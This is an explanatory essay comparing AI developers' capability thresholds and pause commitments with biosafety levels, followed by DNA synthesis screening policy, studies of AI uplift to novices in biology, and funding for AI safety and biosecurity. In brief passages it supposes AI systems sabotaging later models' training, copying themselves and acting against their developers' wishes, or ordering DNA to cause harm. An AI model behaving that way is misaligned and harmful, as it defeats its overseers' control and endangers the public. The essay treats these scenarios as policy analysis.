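Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by the danger they posed. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for the chatbots of the time, which could produce some dangerous information but little that a search engine could not. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

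This version used one number for both the model and its safeguards, as if biologists gave a virus and the laboratory holding it the same label. In October 2024 Anthropic separated them. "Capability thresholds" described what a model could do, much like biology's risk groups, and the AI Safety Levels described only the safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to work out the tests for each new level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities don't come in neat steps. Biology is different in this respect, because a laboratory fit for Nipah virus can safely handle nearly anything less dangerous, while a model could be an expert virologist and still be very bad at working unsupervised.

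Two months later, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It took this precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, keeps the levels only as names for safeguards already in use. For future models, the company calls a specific list of controls "overly rigid". It prefers that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The policy has four thresholds:

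- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- helping better-resourced teams to make new kinds
- having the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, for instance by manipulating how later models are trained
- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

Anthropic still promises at least its level 3 protections for both weapons thresholds. These include access controls, measures against theft, and classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic now includes protection against theft by the most capable governments only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

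### What became of the commitment to pause

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain why the company changed this policy. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be very expensive.

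Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, but Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves those decisions entirely to its judgement.

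Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer an honest limit over a promise the company would probably not have kept. They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have shown the public that the danger was serious in a way that no published risk assessment can.

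Anthropic's point about incentives is correct, but it applies to any tier that costs money. Biologists also work faster and more cheaply at a lower biosafety level. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of its bat coronavirus work at level 2, which some virologists elsewhere thought too low. For the most dangerous agents, the United States responded to this incentive by sending inspectors and kept the requirements in place.

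The new policy faced its first serious test in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing to the US financial regulator in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. According to the safety document for its newest model, dated the day before the filing, that model had probably not met the threshold.

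On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that he had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

The policy may not have required either step. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close. He described the delay as voluntary. Anthropic therefore slowed down even after dropping its commitment to pause, which is some evidence against the worst fears about dropping it. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can change it.

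OpenAI never adopted numbered levels. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases either kind of model, and also during development if the model is Critical. It reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Because of exceptions like this one, the commitments in such policies to withhold models that lack safeguards were never very firm, though Mengesha describes them as firm.

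### The two systems on five points

| | Biosafety levels | AI companies' thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | The hazard of a known agent and a planned procedure | What a model could do, or help someone do |
| Stability of the measure | Changes slowly, usually after new evidence about an agent | Anthropic rewrote thresholds three times between April and July 2026 |
| Who assigns the tier | The scientist in charge, often with a biosafety committee | The developer, with some outside review |
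| If safeguards are missing | A committee can refuse approval; inspectors can stop work on select agents | The developer decides whether to delay |
| Who enforces | Funding agencies, and federal inspectors for select agents | Mainly the developer |

The difference in stability reflects more than careless drafting. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon concerned catastrophes "far beyond" Covid-19. From May, it included catastrophes comparable to Covid-19, but the test of the model's ability became more specific. The test was now whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred specialists in the world.

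The research threshold was even harder to define. Anthropic's test is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have without it. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective (nine times nine). In July the company added that steady progress would not meet this test, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Two companies could therefore rely equally on AI for research, yet only one would meet the test because the other had run short of chips. Anthropic kept a separate criterion, under which a model would also reach the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

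Even without a change of definition, Anthropic was finding it hard to classify its models. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold then in force, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A biosafety committee also has to use judgement, but it can look up how often a virus has infected laboratory workers.

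Outside review of these decisions has improved. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the August report, using a private version provided by Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

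Readers can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Laboratory inspectors also keep secrets, but they can close a laboratory they disagree with, whereas METR could only publish its disagreement.

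The law adds a little enforcement. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, though the developer writes that framework itself. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Mathur reports that under this proposal, regulators could block the training or release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. Their power would be similar to that of the inspectors who stopped the work at Fort Detrick.

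### From lists of pathogens to the consequences of research

Biosafety levels protect against accidents with the agents a laboratory already has. After the H5N1 bird flu experiments of 2011, US officials also needed rules for research that creates more dangerous ones. Their 2012 policy applied to seven kinds of experiment with 15 agents and toxins, so a scientist could quickly check whether a project was covered.

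The list had obvious gaps, and later policies were based more on what a pathogen could do. A 2017 framework covered any engineered pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease, and a 2024 policy combined that idea with a longer list. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. It was due within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but took more than 14 months.

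The new policy, which the White House released on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy's two-part test. The work must be capable of causing significant harm to society, and it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct agent.

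If a project might produce one of these outcomes, the researcher and an institutional review body must weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks before it can continue. Researchers and institutions must also attest that the proposed work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent board will review cases for all federal agencies. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, describes this as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. It is a single standard, but "significant negative societal consequences" is at least as subjective as a list of names.

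Capability thresholds resemble this new approach much more than the old lists. Anthropic judges a model by what someone could do with it, not by whether it belongs to a named family. The closest thing to a list in AI policy is a threshold for the computing power used in training, which California uses to decide which models its law covers. Like a list of viruses, this threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

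A list can cover only the dangers that people thought of when they wrote it. The 2012 list contained no coronaviruses, so it would not have covered an experiment that made a bat coronavirus spread more easily between people. The 2026 policy would clearly cover that experiment if it were federally funded.

An Australian experiment published in 2001 shows how a test of consequences can be unclear. Researchers who wanted to control mouse plagues added a gene to mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus instead killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated. This was one of the seven outcomes, but the virus did not infect people. The danger was that someone might try the same change on smallpox. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that made the result a significant threat to society or only a threat to mice. Before the experiment, they would have had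 little reason to stop it.

Anthropic's decision in November had the same difficulty. It was based on a forecast about models that did not yet exist, and people with the same evidence could have disagreed.

Vague rules can also stop useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A researcher who must sign a statement about possible consequences may well drop a borderline vaccine project. A short list of work that always crosses the threshold, with a test of consequences for the rest, would give scientists more certainty without again leaving unlisted viruses uncovered. AI developers could do the same by naming a few specific abilities that always require the strongest safeguards.

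According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the pathogen policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor biological research that uses AI, but does not prohibit funding for it.

### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the comparison between a model and a pathogen. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that whether AI does harm depends on who uses it and where. A persuasive email might be meant to advertise shoes or to steal passwords, and the model that writes it lacks the context to distinguish the two. Email providers and banks have more of that context, so they are better placed to stop the fraud.

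Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prioritize resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are wary of policies that restrict powerful models to a few organizations, because these policies are hard to enforce once many groups can build such models. The policies also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose mistakes would affect all their customers at once.

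Computer security supports their case, because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw in a program also lets its owner find and fix it. Anthropic says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei described this as typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. A rule that kept this ability from everyone would have left those problems unfixed.

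People who favour restriction reply that some abilities are dangerous wherever they appear, and their best example is a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. Very few people have a legitimate need for complete instructions, and a single success could kill millions. Defenders also can't respond to a new virus as quickly as they can patch a program. Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, but the West first authorised a fully tested one about eleven months after the virus's genome was published.

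How much current models help a beginner is a separate question, which researchers study through tests of biological uplift. If the help is small, the case for restriction is weak for now. The reply also does little to justify restricting general skills such as programming or persuasion, which have far more legitimate users than attackers.

Biology differs from AI less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The danger from a pathogen also depends on its setting, which is why the biosafety level changes with the procedure and why measles does far less damage where most people are vaccinated. The more important difference is that an escaped virus copies itself without anyone's help, whereas most misuse of AI requires a person to keep acting, and the police or a bank can interrupt them. That protection disappears if the misuse produces a virus, or if an AI system can copy itself and act against its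 developer's wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the loss-of-control scenario highly speculative, so much of the dispute is about how likely it is.

Mengesha accepts that prevention deserves most of the effort against existential risks, but argues that companies and governments have neglected response so badly that the next dollar may do more good if spent on response.

Restriction and resilience also depend on each other. According to Mathur, Chinese models usually trail American ones by six to twelve months, and Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. Withholding a dangerous biological ability from an American model may therefore delay the danger by only a year or so. Masks, better ventilation and faster vaccine production take at least that long to put in place, so governments would need to start on them before any model crosses the threshold.

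## Screening DNA orders, a measure that serves both fields

Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer, with or without AI, still has to make it in a laboratory. That usually requires DNA, which specialist companies build to order. Biosecurity specialists have worked on checking these orders, which policymakers call synthesis screening, since the early 2000s, and the idea entered US AI policy in 2023. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Five months later, the White House announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

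### What a supplier checks

Biologists order DNA from companies for vaccines, diagnostic tests and many other ordinary purposes. The customer sends a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Some laboratories have their own machine for making DNA, called a benchtop synthesiser. Companies also sell made-to-order RNA, and officials call both DNA and RNA "nucleic acids".

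To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether anything about the customer is suspicious, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. A match does not prove bad intent, since a vaccine developer may have good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. Staff therefore need to know who the customer is and what the DNA is for. US health department guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that anyone who passes such material on verify the recipient, and that everyone involved keep records, which investigators could use to trace a pathogen to its source.

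DNA orders are a good point to check because a laboratory's other supplies reveal little. An article in War on the Rocks by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering points out that laboratories worldwide use the same cells and enzymes for routine medical work. Only the DNA identifies a particular virus. Suppliers can make the same checks whether a customer copied a sequence from a scientific paper or got help from a chatbot. Screening also needs no cooperation from AI developers, which is useful because they have little control over models that anyone can download.

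AI design tools can weaken screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that researchers published one such flaw in October 2025, but only after screening companies had shipped fixes. The software therefore needs regular updates, and someone has to pay for them and check that suppliers install them.

### Why voluntary screening leaves gaps

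In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history with that event and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen orders voluntarily.

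Many of the largest suppliers still screen orders, but screening costs money and takes time, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. The preamble to the new US policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

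Most safety rules remove a large share of the harm if 80 per cent of companies comply, but one careless DNA supplier can undo the screening done by all the others. ChinaTalk notes that a system could work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically.

Even ambitious targets leave room for such a failure. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applied only to companies that screened, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would screen well (0.8 × 0.9), and 28 per cent would not. Those 28 per cent might make a much smaller share of sales, since the biggest firms already take part in screening. But a target based on sales would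 not solve the problem either, because a dangerous order could be very small.

Sentinel Bio also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. That limits how strictly suppliers can screen orders, because nearly all customers are legitimate and even a small rate of false alarms would delay much useful research.

### How screening moved through US policy

| Date | Step | What it did |
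|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Led to a federal screening framework |
| April 2024 | The framework | Made screening by suppliers a condition of federal life sciences funding |
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked the AI order | Removed the framework's original basis |
| May 2025 | President Trump's order on biological research | Gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework |
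| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan | Supported enforceable screening for institutions with federal research money |
| January 2026 | The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill | Would make suppliers screen whoever the customer is |
| November 2026 | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Replaced the 2024 framework |

Screening policy appeared first in an AI order, then in an order about biology and then in the AI Action Plan. The Biden and Trump administrations both supported it. The Action Plan called for enforcement, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened orders.

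Although the parties agreed, the framework's replacement, due in August 2025, did not appear until 5 November 2026, 15 months late. While officials worked on it, the government's page on the old framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that a new version would follow. More than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House science office to ask whether the new version existed.

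According to ChinaTalk, biosecurity dropped off the administration's agenda until a series of incidents involving advanced AI revived interest. If so, worry about AI helped a stalled biosecurity measure. The timing fits, but the same order's policy on dangerous pathogen research had also been late when it came out in July, so officials may have been working through a backlog.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering its own rules. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar co-sponsors. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a short-term "stopgap" while the government develops a more complete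 system. A narrower House bill also has sponsors from both parties. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The June 2026 call for a law

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They ask Congress to require suppliers and manufacturers of synthesis machines to check sequences, verify customers and keep records. They want Congress to act in the current session, and suggest that states consider their own rules based on existing guidelines.

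The signatories argue that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments recognised the danger from mail-order DNA decades ago. They add that AI makes screening more urgent, because lack of knowledge has kept most people from making biological weapons and AI may weaken that barrier. They call the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed". Semafor's short account reported their warning that AI systems outperform specialist virologists on many questions but left out this qualification.

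Semafor also described the letter as a call for laws to stop people using AI to create bioweapons, but the letter's proposal is narrower. It would regulate the companies that make DNA and synthesis machines, and it includes no limits on AI models. An AI executive could therefore support it without accepting any new duty.

Some DNA companies also signed, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Suppliers that already screen would benefit if competitors had to pay for screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the problems lawmakers need to avoid. Congress should ask smaller suppliers what compliance would cost them, though the large firms' interest does not make the proposal wrong.

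The breadth of support for screening is more persuasive than any single name. Sayash Kapoor signed the letter even though he rejects the comparison between AI models and pathogens. Screening fits his view that society should put its defences where people try to cause harm. Gerald Parker, the biosecurity expert who left the White House in July 2025, also signed. Franz (2026) adds an economic argument to the security one in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, presenting screening as a way to protect the American biotechnology industry.

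### What is binding in late 2026

The November policy takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027. People and institutions with federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers.

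New benchtop machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised. NTI explains that an institution that violates the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check what their staff buy.

The policy does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. It encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce this. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, while one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen anyone. Separate rules on select agents restrict who may hold genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but they do not require suppliers to screen every order.

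Biosecurity researchers gave the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen every customer, and he expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. A future president could change the policy without asking Congress.

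NTI wants Congress to extend the system to every supplier that sells to customers in the United States or abroad. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening software against sequences designed with AI.

Other governments have moved in the same direction but have imposed few binding duties so far. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a Biotech Act, but the proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins discusses these initiatives and one in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread through trade. A foreign supplier that wanted to sell to American universities would have to meet the NIST standard, and might then apply it to all its customers.

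That incentive is weaker for suppliers that do not need American customers. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US-China talks on AI. Screening is an unusually easy subject for those talks because both countries would suffer in a pandemic, and neither would have to slow its AI industry or reveal how its best models work.

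### How much AI helps a beginner

The urgency of screening depends partly on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The most direct evidence is a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use the leading chatbots of the time, while the other could use the internet but no chatbots.

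Four people in the chatbot group (about 5 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could also have reduced the chance of success.

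So the trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. Because only nine people completed the main sequence, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the chatbots. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave incorrect advice. Many biologists had assumed novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, which written advice can't easily supply. If incorrect advice also contributed, a more accurate model might help them more.

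Written tests have given more worrying results. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked small groups to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model's help scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those written with only the internet. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) likewise reports that controlled trials have found uplift for people with modest scientific backgrounds. These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial, because someone can write a much better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

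Reviews of the evidence have also become more cautious about ruling out risks. In 2025, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* concluded that AI tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but not a new virus, partly because suitable data did not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, noted that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.

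Later work has made the National Academies' conclusion partly out of date. According to the Hindustan Times, Science published a study in August 2026 in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. All of them infect bacteria, not people. War on the Rocks reports that only designs at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus worked, and that making them took a lot of skilled manual labour. AI could therefore produce variations on existing viruses, but this study does not show that it can invent a new kind.

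Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence that some people want such help, but they don't show how much difference it would make. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it cut the cost of the ingredients for making a test protein by about 40 per cent over six rounds of experiments. People still had to keep the laboratory running, but if automation spreads, the need for hands-on skill will be a weaker barrier than it was for the novices of 2025.

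Results from mid-2025 models do not set an upper limit on what late-2026 models can do, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and users have had more time to learn how to question them. Higher test scores do not necessarily mean large uplift, since the 2025 models also scored well on biology tests and their users still struggled in the laboratory. Finding out requires repeating the trial, but no comparable study of 2026 models had appeared by early October. Even a prompt repeat would take time to publish. Hong and colleagues needed about half a year after their trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models.

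Screening is a sensible response to this uncertainty because it helps whether uplift is small or large. It hinders skilled attackers who do not need a chatbot, and if uplift is large, it will also stop more attempts because more people will reach the stage of trying to buy DNA.

### Nine measures for different attackers

A state laboratory with its own equipment could do without commercial suppliers, so screening cannot be the only safeguard. RAND published a strategy in August 2026 with nine measures against the use of AI to design and release a biological weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

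Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes how the researchers began with different kinds of attacker, from individuals with few resources to states. They followed each kind through the steps before an attack, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and then looked at how each measure would make particular steps harder. This approach, called defence in depth, aims to make several imperfect barriers work together.

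If three independent barriers each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in eight will get past all three. But barriers against attackers are rarely independent, because a team skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the others. RAND therefore assigns different measures to different attackers. Limits on information and materials may stop individuals with few resources. States and other well-equipped groups can often avoid such limits, so governments have to deter them by convincing them that an attack would hurt them and is unlikely to succeed.

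RAND also recommends adding detection to the limits on access, through a central system for sharing information. An attacker might question several AI models and approach several DNA suppliers, and each company would see only an ambiguous part of this activity. The parts could form a recognisable pattern when combined, but no single company can combine them. Under the November policy, flagged DNA orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. This is a small part of what RAND recommends, and it does not connect the orders with suspicious conversations on AI services.

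A central system would create its own risks by collecting sensitive information. A drug company's DNA orders may reveal what product it is developing, and people's conversations with chatbots can contain medical or personal details. Collecting more information would help the system detect patterns, but it would also make a leak more damaging. Before building the system, governments would have to decide what companies may share and under what conditions. RAND recommends investing early because new research, legal changes and agreements between countries all take time.

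### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government is also funding a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. An announcement in the St Kitts Nevis Observer describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

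OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant systems. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. A company can supply credits for less than their listed price, and the lab can't use them to pay a virologist or rent a building, so its £300 million will buy less than the same amount in cash would. The lab will also rely on two companies whose products may add to the risks it studies, so its independence will depend partly on whether it can choose its own research and publish unwelcome findings. A scientific advisory committee will support the lab, but the government has yet to give details.

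Unlike DNA screening, earlier detection and faster vaccine development would help patients whatever the origin of the disease. The announcement places the lab alongside the UK's existing agencies for human health, animal health and defence science, so its tools could reach the people who deal with ordinary outbreaks.

### How far the two priorities overlap

Supporters often present this work as good for both pandemic prevention and AI safety, but how much it helps each depends on the measure and the threat.

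| Threat | DNA screening | Earlier detection and faster medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | No effect | Helps |
| Accident with a pathogen the laboratory already holds | Little effect | Helps |
| Deliberate attack planned without AI | Makes it harder | Helps |
| Deliberate attack planned with AI | Makes it harder | Helps |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Does not prevent it, but may block one route to harm | Helps only if the harm involves disease |

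Screening DNA orders helps both fields address a threat they share, a pandemic that someone starts on purpose. It also protects against attackers who don't use AI, so AI policy that promotes screening has benefits beyond its stated aim. But screening would not have prevented the 2009 influenza pandemic, which came from pigs, and it doesn't enable anyone to shut down a runaway AI model. The supplier's checks would be useful if an AI system acting against its developer's wishes tried to order DNA. According to War on the Rocks, such a system could not currently obtain a virus that way almost unnoticed, because skilled people still have to do the laboratory work.

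A government that counted screening towards both priorities could therefore overestimate what it had done for each. Officials worried mainly about natural outbreaks would still need surveillance and hospital capacity, and those worried mainly about losing control of AI would need measures unrelated to biology.

The War on the Rocks article goes further, arguing that the "cornerstone" of defence against AI-assisted attacks is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. AI tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't create one unlike anything in nature, so the near-term threat resembles those that health agencies already prepare for. Slowing down the leading chatbots would achieve less against biological threats than against cyber attacks, because the most useful design tools are specialised programs that take a fraction of the resources to build and are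 therefore harder to restrict. The article also supports DNA screening as an addition to pandemic defences.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University takes a similar view. She calls screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help whether a pandemic was natural or man-made.

An earlier article in War on the Rocks (2026) makes the opposing case. For years, the United States used the same systems against natural disease and biological weapons, which was efficient while the two threats looked alike. The article argues that an adversary with AI could now design a pathogen to defeat those systems. An attacker could study a country's drug stockpile and choose mutations accordingly, which does not happen with natural disease.

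This objection is much stronger against some defences than others. A stockpile of one drug, or of a vaccine for one strain, is useful only if it works against the pathogen that appears. Protective masks and cleaner indoor air work against airborne viruses in general, and a factory that can switch quickly to a new vaccine can be built before anyone knows which vaccine it will make. A government that is unsure whether the next pandemic will be natural or deliberate has good reason to favour these general defences over stockpiles for a single known virus.

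## How money and staff are divided between AI and pandemics

Few measures serve both fields as DNA screening does, so anyone with a budget for catastrophic risks has to decide how much goes to AI and how much to pandemics. In philanthropy, many of these decisions are made by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It makes grants on behalf of wealthy donors, the most important of whom are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of the couple's giving has so far gone to global health.

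### Coefficient Giving's grants

The latest totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published after August 2026.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Biosecurity as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | Roughly 13% |

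The AI figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), so they may exclude grants for AI policy. The last percentage is too low because it compares a full-year forecast with a part-year total. Biosecurity has therefore kept roughly the same share while its budget grew fivefold. At least at this funder, the rapid growth in AI grants hasn't taken money away from pandemic work.

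Coefficient Giving's AI programme has grown faster than its managers expected. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. In August, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. That is about as much as all the biosecurity grants of the year so far.

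Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because AI that transforms the economy may arrive within a few years and a wave of new donors may soon enter these fields. The second reason applies equally to biosecurity. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving would rather fund them now than in two years. To move faster, its staff have cut back their checks. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. That pace probably means more weak plans get funded, which is justified only if the deadline is as close as the staff fear.

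The biosecurity team has a four-part plan against engineered pandemics: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings in which pathogens spread less easily, detection systems that aren't limited to pathogens chosen in advance, and faster development of drugs and vaccines. It also works on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

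### Reasons for funding several causes

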